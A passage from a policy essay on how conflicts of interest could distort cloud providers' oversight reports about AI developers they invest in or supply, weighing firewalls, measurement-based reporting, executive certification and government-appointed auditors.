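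The FTC staff also worry that providers could use what they learn about a partner's models to build competing ones, while an overseer wants the provider to know as much as possible. The provider could satisfy both by keeping oversight records in a compliance team that its sales staff and model builders cannot consult, much as a bank keeps its suspicious activity reports away from the staff who deal with the customer. This separation would be easy to require but difficult to check from outside, and a competitor's engineers would have a strong interest in the records.

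On balance, governments should not preserve exclusive contracts for the sake of oversight. An exclusive provider has the fullest records, but it usually also has the most to lose from using them, and it can use the developer's dependence for commercial ends. Without exclusivity, a government could recover most of the lost information by requiring every large provider to report, but it would struggle to undo a developer's dependence on a single supplier.

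### Leaving less to the provider's judgement

A provider's financial stake in a developer affects reports that require judgement much more than reports that only require measurement. Banks file both kinds. They must report every cash transaction above $10,000, and they must also report any activity they find suspicious. A conflict of interest can do little to distort the cash reports, because the bank has no discretion and an examiner can check them against its books. Reports of suspicious activity depend on an employee deciding that a valuable customer's behaviour looks suspicious.

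A cloud rule could follow the first approach for most purposes. Amazon would report figures for each job run on its largest groups of linked chips, whoever the customer was, and a false figure would have to match Anthropic's own accounts to escape detection. Only warnings that a model was dangerous would still depend on judgement.

A legal duty to report would be more effective if it carried personal penalties. Since 2002, American chief executives have had to certify their companies' financial reports, and one who wilfully certifies a false report can face up to 20 years in prison. A similar certificate for compute records would deter an executive equally whether the company's stake was worth $3 billion or $300 billion. Company fines would need to grow with the size of the contract or stake to deter as well.

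Independent auditors could check both the numbers and the decisions not to report. But if the provider chose and paid the auditor, the auditor would depend on the provider much as the provider depends on the developer. The government could appoint the auditor instead, as American authorities do when they place a monitor inside a bank after a conviction, such as TD Bank in 2024.

Direct reporting to government would also let officials compare two accounts of the same training run. If Anthropic and Amazon each reported separately, neither could be sure what the other had filed. The partners could agree on a false figure beforehand, but they would have to involve staff at both companies, any of whom might tell a regulator.

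Regulators could also reserve closer checks for providers with a serious conflict of interest. A rule might require an outside audit when a provider owns more than 10 percent of the developer, which would cover Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google with Anthropic. The rule should also consider how much of a provider's revenue comes from the developer. SpaceX earned more than a third of its revenue from Anthropic between July and September 2026, so it would have as much reason as those investors to stay quiet about a problem.
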